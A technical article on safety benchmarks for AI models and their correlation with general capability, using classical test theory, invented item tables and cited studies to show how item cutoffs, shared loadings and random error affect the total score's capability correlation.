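# Choosing which items to drop so that a safety benchmark does not track general capability: item cutoffs and the correlation of the total score

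## Why safety benchmarks are checked against general capability

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks that researchers use to compare how safely AI models behave. It may contain harmful requests that a model should refuse, questions that invite a false answer, or situations in which an AI agent could do damage. Developers publish the scores, and people use them to rank models and claim progress on safety. Such a claim holds only if the scores rose because the models became safer. On many benchmarks, scores also rise when models become more capable in general (better at reasoning, recalling facts, and following instructions), so a bigger model gets a better safety score even if nobody did any safety work on it.

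A test builder who wants to weaken the correlation between a safety benchmark's scores and general capability can measure how closely safe responses to each prompt track capability, then drop the prompts where they track it most closely. This is easy to do, but it is harder to determine whether the resulting total score is uncorrelated with capability. Stating that problem precisely requires a few terms.

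### Models, items and scores

The check starts from a table with one row per model and one column per item, where an item is one prompt or task in the benchmark. Each entry is a model's score on an item, usually 1 for the safe response and 0 otherwise. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of such binary scores. Such tables can be large. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used one with 77 models and 400 items, or 30,800 entries, for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

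The response that counts as safe depends on the item. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, a model scores 1 on an item by answering it.

Here is an invented table, small enough to check by hand.

| Model | Capability score | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
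| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Correlation with capability score | | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The total score is the sum of a model's item scores (or their mean, which ranks the models in the same order). Model 5 gave the safe response on three of four items, so its total is 3, or 0.75 as a mean. The capability score is a single number for each model's general capability, here from 1 to 6.

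The bottom row shows correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. An item's capability loading is the correlation, across models, between its score and the capability score. Item D has a loading of 0.68 because two of the three models that fail it are the two weakest. Item A has a loading of only 0.29 because the weakest model passes it, as do the two strongest. The capability correlation is the correlation, across models, between the total score and the capability score, which is 0.96 here.

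An item has no loading if every model behaves the same way on it, because there is no variation to correlate. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of up to 192 models to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. They kept 5,067 items after removing those with no variation or no usable answers.

All of these numbers depend on the model pool, the set of models whose responses went into the table. Changing the models changes the correlations, sometimes by a lot. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. One R-Judge score is the share of harmless records that the model correctly judges harmless. The correlation between this score and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was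 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20 models.

The last term is reliability: the share of the variance in total scores that would recur with a fresh set of equivalent items. Suppose a builder writes a second benchmark of the same length and kind, runs the same models on it, and finds that the two sets of totals correlate at 0.8. Then the reliability is 0.8, and a fifth of the variance in either total is down to chance, such as which particular items went in. (Reliability matters for capability too, because chance variation pulls a measured correlation towards zero.)

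### The 2024 measurement

The practice of checking safety benchmarks against general capability comes largely from *Safetywashing* by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). The title is their word for passing off capability gains as safety gains. They complained that people argued about whether a research area was "really" safety or just capability under another name. Both sides had plausible verbal arguments, but hardly anyone measured the relationship.

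Their method needs no access to single items. They took 12 capability benchmarks, covering topics such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and collected every model's score on each. They then standardized each benchmark by subtracting the mean across models and dividing by the standard deviation. This gives every benchmark mean 0 and variance 1, so none dominates because of its scale.

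Next came principal component analysis, a standard technique for boiling many correlated measurements down to a few. The first principal component is the set of weights for which the weighted sum of the standardized scores differs as much as possible between models (the squares of the weights must add up to 1, or the sum could grow without limit). If z<sub>ij</sub> is the standardized score of model i on benchmark j, and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of that benchmark, the capability score of model i is

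capability score<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>i1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>i2</sub> + … + w<sub>12</sub>z<sub>i12</sub>.

In the main pool, capability scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. A score is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

For the last step they turned every safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and computed its Spearman correlation with the capability score. Spearman's correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if the two scores put the models in the same order, and −1 if the orders are exactly reversed. (The correlations in the small table are of the ordinary kind, Pearson's, which works on the values themselves. With capability scores spaced as evenly as those, Spearman's gives the same figures.)

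The main pool was 26 chat models with openly available weights. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance in their capability benchmark scores, which is enough for a single number to justify speaking of "general capability". Ren and colleagues also write their correlations as percentages, so a capability correlation of 70% means a correlation of 0.70, not a share of variance.

MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that people used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a capability correlation of 78.7%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing. They also report that the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. This second comparison slightly overstates their case, because MT-Bench's figure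 is its correlation with a composite of 12 capability benchmarks, which is steadier than any one of them and so correlates better with other tests. It seems fairer to compare MT-Bench with each of the 12 benchmarks' own correlation with the composite, which ranges from 61.5% to 89.7%. MT-Bench would rank second to last among them, but it still looks like another capability benchmark.

At the other end, they treat correlations below 40% as low. They don't derive this cutoff, so it is best read as a convention. It is also imprecise with only 26 models, because by the usual approximation an estimate of 40% has a 95% interval from roughly 0% to 70%. That interval assumes the models are unrelated, but eight of them come from the Qwen-1.5 family.

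A benchmark's correlation with capability can also be negative. It was −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking conduct in text-based games, and −66.8% for a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Ren and colleagues call both of these low, which makes sense for their purpose, since nobody can advertise a bigger model with a score that gets worse as models grow. But at −66.8%, the score still follows capability quite closely, falling as capability rises, and a builder who wants a score unrelated to capability should worry about that as well.

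In a paper published at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability or with the computing power spent on training. They recommended that every new safety benchmark report its capability correlation, and they called for regular reassessment as training methods change. Their percentages describe open models from 2024 and earlier, so applying them to current models would require new measurements.

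Later papers also report correlations with capability, but they don't always use the same method. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models reach for dangerous tools, gives a correlation of about 0.10 between its safety score and the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. This is an odd choice of capability score, because Ren and colleagues had counted the same site, under its earlier name, as an alignment benchmark and found that its correlation with capability was 62.1%. Wang and colleagues used the average of standardized scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as their capability score. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) built on the 2024 data and code and used nine benchmarks that it calls "safetywashing-proof", including MACHIAVELLI and the tests of sycophancy.

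### What a low correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2024 paper that a low correlation with general capability "does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark", so it does not prove that a safety benchmark is good. They repeat the point about the bias benchmarks, which had low correlations.

A low correlation with general capability does not show that a benchmark measures safety. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero, and so would one that measured how often a model uses semicolons. A low correlation rules out only the explanation that differences in score simply reflect capability, and only for the pool of models tested. To show that the score reflects safety, a builder needs other evidence, for instance that it predicts how models behave outside the test.

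The choice of metric adds to the difficulty because it can greatly change the correlation. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a phone, general capability correlates at 0.906 with one safety measure and at 0.239 with another, across the same eight agents. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation with MMLU of 0.16 for the score based on harmless records alone, and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to harmless and unsafe records. Spotting the unsafe ones presumably takes some ability. A benchmark that used the first score for its low correlation would give full marks to a model that labels every record harmless.

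A high correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is worthless. More capable models may really be safer in the respect it measures. Ren and colleagues conclude that, in that case, the problem will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers may do more good working on other problems.

### Dropping items instead of the benchmark

If a safety benchmark correlates highly with general capability, a builder who wants a measure that capability doesn't drive could discard it and start over. This is wasteful if only some of the items cause the problem. Writing items, checking them, and setting up a grader that distinguishes safe from unsafe responses all take effort, and a replacement might miss topics that the original covers.

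Often, only some of a benchmark's items are probably responsible for its correlation with capability. BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social bias, has two versions. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so a model that names a culprit anyway is relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated version supplies that information and mostly tests careful reading. Ren and colleagues found a capability correlation of −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the disambiguated ones. HaluEval, which asks models to recognize made-up statements, shows a similar split, with 18.4% for its question-answering part and about 89% for its dialogues. Discarding either benchmark entirely would also remove the part that is only weakly correlated with capability.

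Parts like these are already labeled. Within a part, or in a benchmark without parts, the builder has to choose items by their individual capability loadings. The obvious rule is an item cutoff, which drops every item whose loading exceeds a fixed value.

In the small table, a cutoff of 0.30 removes item D, which has a capability correlation of 0.68. Items A, B and C stay, and all three look harmless at 0.29 each. The new totals are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, with all three stronger models scoring higher than all three weaker ones. The capability correlation of the total falls from 0.96 to 0.88.

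More capable models score slightly higher on each of the three items, but the scores also vary a lot for other reasons. That variation affects different models on different items, so it cancels when the items are added up, while the small advantage accumulates. The numbers in the table were chosen to make the variation cancel exactly, which is possible with three items and six models but won't happen with real items. Real benchmarks, however, have hundreds of items, so small advantages have far more opportunity to add up.

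The 2024 data show a similar pattern. ETHICS is a benchmark of everyday moral judgement in five parts, whose capability correlations in chat models were 38.8%, 50.9%, 69.3%, 73.5% and 75.0%. The correlation for ETHICS as a whole was 82.2%, higher than for any of its parts. The whole also had a higher correlation than every part in the 27 base models (models without the later training for chat). This doesn't always happen, since HaluEval as a whole had a correlation of 56.7% in chat models, well below that of its dialogue part. The item loadings alone therefore don't show whether the total score tracks capability, and a builder who has applied a cutoff still has to check the total, even if each kept item is only weakly related to capability.

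## Calculating the capability correlation of the total score from its items

A builder with the full table of responses can add up each model's item scores and correlate the totals with the capability scores, but the result doesn't show which items produce the correlation or how it would change if some were dropped. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for tests scored by adding up items, has an identity that relates the total's correlation to the individual items. The usual reference is Gulliksen's *Theory of Mental Tests* (1950).

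### The exact identity

The derivation uses covariance, the average product of two variables' deviations from their means. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations (SDs), so the covariance between one item and capability is

item SD × capability loading × SD of the capability scores.

Covariances add up, which means that the covariance between the total score and capability is the sum of these products over all items. Dividing that sum by the SD of the capability scores and by the SD of the total gives

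capability correlation = Σ (item SD × capability loading) / SD of the total,

where Σ stands for a sum over all items. The SD of the total breaks up in the same way. The variance of the total is its covariance with itself, and that is the sum of every item's covariance with the total. Dividing by the SD of the total leaves

SD of the total = Σ (item SD × item-total correlation),

where the item-total correlation is the correlation, across models, between an item's score and the total score. Substituting this into the line above gives the identity:

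capability correlation = Σ (item SD × capability loading) / Σ (item SD × item-total correlation).

The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation, whatever the items measure, as long as the same models answered every item. Spearman's correlation, which Ren and colleagues used, can't be broken down by item this way, although the two are usually close.

We can check this with the small table of four items and six models. Every item has a pass rate of one half, so the four SDs are equal and cancel. The capability loadings add up to 1.56. The item-total correlations for items A to D are 0.41, 0, 0.41 and 0.82, which add up to 1.63 before rounding. The capability correlation is therefore 1.56/1.63 = 0.96, as before. Dropping item D removes nearly half of the summed loading, lowering the numerator to 0.88, but the capability correlation falls only to 0.88 because the denominator also falls, to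 1.00.

Item B's correlation with the total rose from 0 to 0.33 in the process, although no model changed its answer to item B. An item-total correlation depends on which other items are in the test, so a builder has to recalculate the correlations for all remaining items after every removal.

The item SDs matter whenever pass rates differ. An item scored 0 or 1 with pass rate p has an SD of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 if half the models pass, 0.3 if 90% pass and 0.1 if 99% pass. If exactly one of 77 models fails an item (the number of models in the HarmBench table that Spagliardi and colleagues used), the item's SD is 0.11. If the failing model is very weak, 2.5 SDs below the average in capability, the item's loading is 0.29 and the item contributes about 0.03 to the numerator. An item with the same loading that half the models pass contributes about 0.14, more than four times as much. Items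 that nearly all models pass or fail therefore hardly affect the capability correlation, even if their loadings are moderate. As models improve and more items have pass rates near 0 or 1, the correlation comes to depend on the few items that still separate models.

*Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* (Smits, van der Ark and Conijn, 2017) writes the denominator in terms of the correlations between pairs of items. This shows that, all else being equal, the total correlates more weakly with an outside variable if the items correlate strongly with one another. The study used 242 patients' answers to ten questions about depression, and a diagnosis for each patient, to search for five questions whose sum would best predict the diagnosis. The search started with all ten and removed one question at a time. It kept the question with the lowest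 correlation with the diagnosis (0.13) and dropped one that correlated at 0.25. The question it kept correlated only weakly with the other questions, so it added little to the denominator, while the one it dropped correlated strongly with them.

The same arithmetic applies to a safety benchmark, where the goal is instead a total score that predicts capability poorly. Removing items with high loadings shrinks the numerator, and adding items that correlate with one another for reasons unrelated to capability enlarges the denominator. Ranking items by their loadings addresses only the numerator.

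### How weak loadings add up

The identity describes a finished table. To see what happens as a benchmark gets longer, it helps to have a simple model of where the differences between models come from. Rescale each item's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, and write

item score = L × capability + G × safety component + error.

The safety component is what the items still measure in common after capability is accounted for. It is a statistical remainder, so separate evidence is needed to show whether it is safety. Both components also have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated, so L is the item's capability loading and G is its safety loading, the correlation between the item's score and the safety component. The error is specific to that item. Since the item's variance is 1, the error has variance E = 1 − L² − G².

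Now add up k such items. Each one contains the same capability term, so the total contains kL times capability, and likewise kG times the safety component. The errors are independent, so they partly cancel, and only their variances add up, to kE. The variance of the total is k²L² + k²G² + kE, and its covariance with capability is kL. Dividing the covariance by the SD of the total, and then top and bottom by k, gives

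capability correlation = L / √(L² + G² + E/k).

If the items differ, L, G and E stand for the means over all items, and the formula is still exact under the model.

If an item has a capability loading of 0.15, capability accounts for about 2% of the variance in models' scores on it (0.15 squared), and most builders would readily keep it. The table gives the correlation between capability and the total score on a set of such items, for three safety loadings.

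| Number of items | G = 0 | G = 0.25 | G = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

If the items share only capability (G = 0), 100 of them make a decent capability test and 400 make an excellent one. With a safety loading of 0.25, the total score's correlation with capability levels off at about 0.51 as items are added.

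The capability correlation levels off because test length affects only the error term, E/k. As k grows, E/k approaches zero and the correlation approaches L / √(L² + G²), which depends only on the ratio L/G. To keep a long test's capability correlation below c, L/G must be below c / √(1 − c²). For c = 0.40, the threshold below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low, L/G must be below about 0.44. Items with a capability loading of 0.15 then need safety loadings above 0.34 on average.

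The total's correlation with capability depends on the ratio of the items' capability loadings to their safety loadings, so a benchmark with lower loadings can have the higher correlation. If a benchmark has 400 items that each load 0.05 on capability and 0.05 on the safety component, its total correlates with capability at 0.58. If the items instead load 0.30 on capability and 0.70 on safety, the correlation is only 0.39. An item cutoff of 0.10 would keep every item in the first benchmark and discard every item in the second, even though the first benchmark's total tracks capability more closely.

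The obvious difficulty is that nobody observes safety loadings directly. However, a builder can do without them. Revelle and Garner, in *Measurement*, a handbook chapter on constructing psychological scales, give a version of the formula that uses the mean correlation between pairs of items. With r for that mean, it can be written as

capability correlation = L / √(r + (1 − r)/k).

For similar items under the two-component model, r equals L² + G², and this is the same formula as before. Both L and r can be calculated directly from the table of responses.

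We can test the formula on an example from Revelle and Garner's chapter, with gender as the outside variable. From a survey of 50 questions by Gruber and colleagues, they picked the ten most correlated with gender, including questions about watching romantic films, doing yoga and writing computer programs. After reversing the questions that correlated negatively, the individual correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.45, with a mean of 0.38. The reported internal consistency of the ten questions implies a mean correlation between them of about 0.22. Putting 0.38, 0.22 and k = 10 into the formula gives 0.70. The measured correlation for the sum was 0.69, far above that of any single question. Ten questions were enough to produce this correlation because their individual correlations with gender were much higher than 0.15.

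### The same effect in psychological tests

Psychologists have known for decades that items that correlate weakly with one another can add up to a total that largely reflects what they share, and they have mostly considered this useful. *Incorporating General Intelligence Into Epidemiology and the Social Sciences* (Lubinski and Humphreys, 1997) gives an example of 30 vocabulary questions whose average correlation with one another is only 0.25. About 91% of the variance in the total comes from what the questions share, and the remaining 9% is random error. The paper cites Green (1978) for the general point that adding up enough items makes what is peculiar to each one a very small part of the total.

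Another of their examples is closer to the problem of building a safety benchmark. They report that general intelligence can be measured with questions about sports, the Bible, home economics or the military. Each question correlates only slightly with intelligence, so the test needs more questions than an ordinary intelligence test, but with enough of them its score correlates with other things in much the same way. Nobody would guess from reading the questions that the total measures intelligence. Humphreys (1994) states as a rule for test construction that the trait can account for any nonzero share of an item's variance, however small, because the builder can make up for a small share by adding parallel items. The total score of a safety benchmark can therefore track general capability even if each item correlates with it only slightly.

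A total score can reflect more than one thing that its items share. Revelle and Garner report results for 472 people who took a personality questionnaire twice, several weeks apart. Its 24 neuroticism items correlated with one another at just 0.15 on average, yet their total was stable, correlating at 0.79 between the two occasions. Revelle and Garner estimate that a single factor common to all 24 items accounted for only 43% of the variance in the total. The other repeatable differences came from smaller groups of items with something in common, or from features of single items that people answered the same way both times. A safety benchmark's total may likewise be stable even though it reflects several different things.

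Research on test bias reached the same conclusion about shared influences that are unwelcome. Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, distinguish the ability a test is meant to measure from other abilities that also affect the answers, which they call nuisance determinants. Their example is a mathematics test with word problems that demand sophisticated English. Each problem may disadvantage people who learned English as a second language only slightly, possibly too slightly to detect, but the whole test can still be substantially biased against them.

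A made-up example shows how checking items one at a time can miss this. Suppose a test has 40 word problems, and second-language speakers are three percentage points less likely to solve each one than native speakers with the same mathematical ability. With 500 people in each group and pass rates near one half, the standard error of the difference on one problem is also about three percentage points, so no single problem stands out. If the chance errors are independent, the expected gap over the whole test is 1.2 problems with a standard error of about 0.2, which is easy to detect. Shealy and Stout warn that even testing every item and combining the results with the usual corrections for multiple tests may fail to detect a bias this small on each item.

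Shealy and Stout examine the suspect items together. They match people from the two groups by their scores on items believed to measure only the intended ability, then compare the matched people's summed scores on the suspect items. This works only if there are items that measure only the intended ability. Shealy and Stout admit that identifying them is extremely difficult, and they rely on expert opinion and evidence from outside the test to do it. Someone building a safety benchmark faces the same difficulty, because no statistic can establish that the safety component measures safety.

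The capability correlation is a cruder measure than theirs in one respect. Matching separates bias from a real difference between the groups in the intended ability, whereas the capability correlation combines contamination with any real tendency for more capable models to be safer. The two measures share the additive structure. Hunter, in a thesis comparing two ways of calculating whole-test bias, notes that theory and experiments both treat this bias as the sum of the item biases. He suggests that this may be why researchers have studied single items so much more than whole tests.

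Because the biases add with their signs, they can also cancel. A test can have little overall bias even if some of its items favor one group and others favor the other. Bao, Dayton and Hendrickson (2009), in *Differential Item Functioning Amplification and Cancellation in a Reading Test*, studied questions that come in sets, where the bias of a whole set and the peculiarities of a single question can reinforce or offset each other. Capability loadings also add with their signs in the numerator of the identity, so a negative loading offsets a positive one of the same size if the item SDs are equal. Builders can use this when they select items for a target correlation.

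### An invented pool of 100 items

Different ways of dropping items are easier to compare on the same benchmark. The invented benchmark below has four groups of items.

| Group | Number of items | Capability loading | Safety loading | Error variance per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-heavy | 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Mixed | 50 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Noise-dominated | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
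| Safety-heavy | 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

The capability-heavy items might be questions that a model can't answer safely without specialist knowledge. The mixed items are typical of the benchmark. An item is noise-dominated if differences between models' scores on it reflect neither capability nor the safety component, perhaps because the prompt is ambiguous or the grader is unreliable. A builder would like to have more of the safety-heavy items.

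The capability loadings add up to 20 × 0.50 + 50 × 0.15 + 20 × 0 + 10 × 0.05 = 18. The safety loadings add up to 4 + 12.5 + 0 + 4 = 20.5, and the error variances add up to 88.3. The variance of the total is 18² + 20.5² + 88.3 = 832.6, and its SD is 28.9. Dividing 18 by 28.9 gives a capability correlation of 0.62 for the full pool.

The total score's correlation with capability is well above the ceiling of 0.40, though its correlation with the safety component is somewhat higher, at 20.5 / 28.9 = 0.71. The mean capability loading is 0.18 and the mean safety loading is 0.205, a ratio of 0.88, which is about twice the highest ratio that would keep a long test under the ceiling.

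The capability-heavy items contribute 10 of the 18 points in the numerator. The mixed items contribute 7.5, even though each has a loading of only 0.15, because there are 50 of them.

The pool rests on several assumptions, and changing them noticeably changes the result. One assumption is that all items have the same SD, so a count of safe responses gives the same correlations as a sum of rescaled scores. On a real benchmark with very uneven pass rates, the builder should use the identity with the actual SDs.

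The pool also treats capability and the safety component as uncorrelated, because the safety component is defined as what remains after removing capability. This definition assigns everything that safety and capability share to capability. Suppose instead that someone measured safety independently and found that it correlated with capability at 0.3. If the loadings in the table were the weights of capability and safety in each item, the capability correlation of the total would be 0.74. Even an error-free test of safety alone would correlate with capability at 0.3.

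Independent errors are also a convenient assumption. Builders often write many prompts from one template, and a grader can make the same mistake on similar responses. These shared errors don't cancel as the test gets longer. If the errors on pairs of items in the pool had an average covariance of just 0.02, the capability correlation would fall from 0.62 to 0.56. The benchmark would look slightly better without measuring safety any better. If all the items shared an error, an analysis of the responses would count it as part of the safety component. The identity still holds, because the observed item-total correlations already include the effect of shared errors.

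Finally, the table gives true loadings, which a builder could know only by testing an unlimited number of models. In practice, loadings are estimates. With 77 unrelated models, the standard error of a loading near 0.15 is about 0.11, so an item from the mixed group could easily have an estimated loading of 0 or 0.30. A builder with one such set of estimates couldn't sort the 100 items back into their four groups.

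## Checking whether a low correlation is only noise

A safety benchmark's total score can correlate weakly with capability because it measures something else, or because it contains so much random error that it correlates weakly with everything. Benchmark builders have to find out which is true before choosing which items to drop. Random error lowers the measured correlation with capability without improving the score, so a builder who looks only at that correlation has no reason to reduce the error.

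### How random error lowers a correlation

Think of the total score as a stable part, which would recur with a fresh set of equivalent items, plus random error. The error has nothing to do with capability, so it doesn't change the covariance between the total and capability. It does increase the SD of the total, which is in the denominator of the correlation. Since reliability is the stable part's share of the variance, the SD of the stable part is √reliability times the SD of the total, and therefore

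measured correlation = noise-corrected correlation × √(reliability of the total).

The noise-corrected correlation is the capability correlation that the total would have if it contained no random error. Under the two-component model, the capability correlation levels off at this value as a test gets longer. Random error shrinks the measured correlation, an effect psychologists call attenuation. The usual correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the measured correlation by the square root of the total's reliability.

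If the capability score is noisy too, the right-hand side is also multiplied by the square root of that score's reliability. This factor usually matters less, because a capability score built from a dozen benchmarks is fairly reliable. A reliability of 0.95 lowers the correlation by only 2.5%. Correcting for only one of the two measures is also legitimate. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026), which compares scores computed from people's language with clinical questionnaires, corrects only for the questionnaires, because the reliability of the computed scores is uncertain.

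If 20 items each load 0.30 on capability and 0.30 on the safety component, each set of loadings adds up to 6, and the error variances add up to 16.4. The variance of the total score is 36 + 36 + 16.4 = 88.4, so its SD is 9.4 and its correlation with capability is 6 / 9.4 = 0.64. Capability and the safety component together account for 72 of the 88.4, so the reliability is 0.81.

Adding 200 items on which every model passes or fails by coin toss raises the variance to 288.4 and lowers the reliability to 0.25 and the capability correlation to 0.35. The benchmark now has a "low" correlation by the 40% convention of Ren and colleagues, although its noise-corrected correlation is still 0.71. Its correlation with the safety component also falls, from 0.64 to 0.35. Because random error shrinks all of a score's correlations by the same factor, one quick check is whether the score still correlates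 with something it should correlate with, such as another test of the same behavior.

In the invented pool of 100 items, the effect is much smaller, but it can still reverse a decision. Suppose a builder has dropped the 20 capability-heavy items and requires a capability correlation of at most 0.40. The table compares the remaining items with and without the 20 noise-dominated ones.

| | Noise items kept (80 items) | Noise items dropped (60 items) |
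|---|---|---|
| Capability correlation | 0.395 | 0.405 |
| Correlation with the safety component | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Reliability | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Noise-corrected correlation | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The 80-item version passes and the 60-item version fails, even though the 60-item total tracks the safety component more closely. Adding ten noise items to the 60-item version would have brought its correlation with capability under the ceiling. By the same arithmetic, adding about 1,200 coin-toss items to the full pool of 100 would lower its correlation from 0.62 to 0.40 without removing any capability-heavy items.

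The difference between 0.395 and 0.405 is too small to detect with any real pool of models. With 77 unrelated models, the 95% interval around either value runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The direction of the difference still matters, because a ceiling on the measured correlation favors the worse benchmark, while the noise-corrected value is the same for both versions.

### Where the noise comes from

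Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same model can therefore refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, the label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. Even at temperature zero, where a model always takes the likeliest word, 5% to 12% of the prompts got different labels across the five seeds, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Larsen didn't test larger models, which may behave differently.

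Repeated runs reveal this kind of noise, and averaging them reduces it. But an item whose result changes from run to run may not be mostly noise. If one model refuses a request half the time and another refuses it 95% of the time, single responses are noisy, but the item separates the two models well over enough runs.

Graders also add noise. Larsen compared two language models as graders on the same responses, and they agreed on 89.1% of the labels. One of them also labeled identical responses inconsistently, assigning different labels to 3.6% of identical pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.4% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. The scoring rule also affects how often labels change. Across the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once under three-way grading, 17.8% when partial compliance counted as unsafe, and 11.4% when it counted as safe.

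To check the grader separately from the model, a builder can save the responses and regrade them, first with the same grader and then with a different one. Consistently misreading one model's style matters more than occasional slips, because the error is shared across items and doesn't cancel in the total score. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) warns that grading noise in AI benchmarks may have structure that the usual item statistics assume is absent.

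Ambiguous items are a third source of noise. In an exploratory breakdown by topic, Larsen found that requests about copyrighted material were by far the least stable. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same label for 89% of the 112 copyright prompts, but for none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Models presumably never learned a firm rule for copyright requests because it is unclear whether reciting a copyrighted passage is harmful.

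### Finding the noisy items

To find ambiguous or broken items, a builder can correlate each item with the total of all the other items. The total excludes the item itself because including it would inflate the correlation. In the full invented pool, this item-rest correlation is 0.45 for capability-heavy items, 0.31 for safety-heavy items, 0.27 for mixed items and 0 for noise-dominated items.

The capability-heavy items have the highest item-rest correlations, so a builder shouldn't use this correlation to rank items by quality. It is only useful for finding items near zero, and even this is imprecise because the standard error with 77 models is again about 0.11. A cutoff of 0.14 would keep about two of the 20 noise items and remove about five of the 50 mixed items.

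Averaging several runs first makes the groups easier to separate. If half the error variance of a mixed item comes from run-to-run randomness, averaging five runs raises its item-rest correlation from 0.27 to about 0.34, while the noise items stay at zero. Sida Wang (2025), who was not involved in the audit of agent benchmarks, goes further in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, arguing that when a model's answers vary a lot between runs, there is no reliable way to attribute the noise to particular questions.

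An item can also have a low item-rest correlation without being flawed, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists two reasons. A pass-fail item's correlation can't get very high if its pass rate is far from one half. And if a benchmark covers several distinct topics, an item that fits poorly with the rest may be the only one about its topic. If models differ on an item with a low correlation in the same way across repeated runs, the item measures something, and someone has to read it to find out what.

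The same logic applies to whole parts of a benchmark. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied 30 benchmarks that developers use while training models. They defined signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and noise as the SD of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, dividing both by the mean score. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a ranking of small models held for large ones. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios together had a higher ratio than the full test, and their rankings of small models held for large ones 2.6 percentage points more often.

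Heineman and colleagues suspect that a low signal-to-noise ratio is a sign of flawed questions. Twenty MMLU subjects have errors in at least 5% of their questions, and ten of these are among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This supports their suspicion less than it may seem to, because MMLU has 57 subjects and chance alone would give an overlap of about seven. Their measure of signal also counts any difference between models, including differences in capability. Filtering a safety benchmark by this ratio would therefore remove its noisy parts but might keep the parts that track capability most closely.

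### Estimating reliability

The correction needs a reliability estimate, and the methods for getting one count different things as error.

The simplest check is to run the same items again and correlate the two sets of total scores across models. This captures randomness in the responses and the grading, but not the effect of which items were chosen for the benchmark. Wang separates prediction noise (different answers to the same question) from data noise (a different draw of questions) and notes that repeated runs on fixed questions measure only the first. He found that prediction noise is typically larger when comparing pairs of models, but that the balance depends on temperature. On a coding benchmark, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2. All his data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance on safety benchmarks is an open question.

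Reliability estimated from repeated runs is therefore too high if the aim is to generalize beyond the particular items. Suppose that half the error variance in the 80-item version of the invented pool recurs whenever the same models answer the same items. The reliability estimated from repeated runs would then be 0.91 instead of 0.82, and the corrected correlation would be 0.41 instead of 0.44. Overestimating reliability makes the benchmark look less related to capability than it is.

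Split halves deal with the choice of items. The builder divides the items at random into two halves, correlates the half-scores across models, and averages over many such divisions. Because a half-test is noisier than the whole, its correlation r understates the reliability of the full test, and the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this:

reliability of the full test = 2r / (1 + r).

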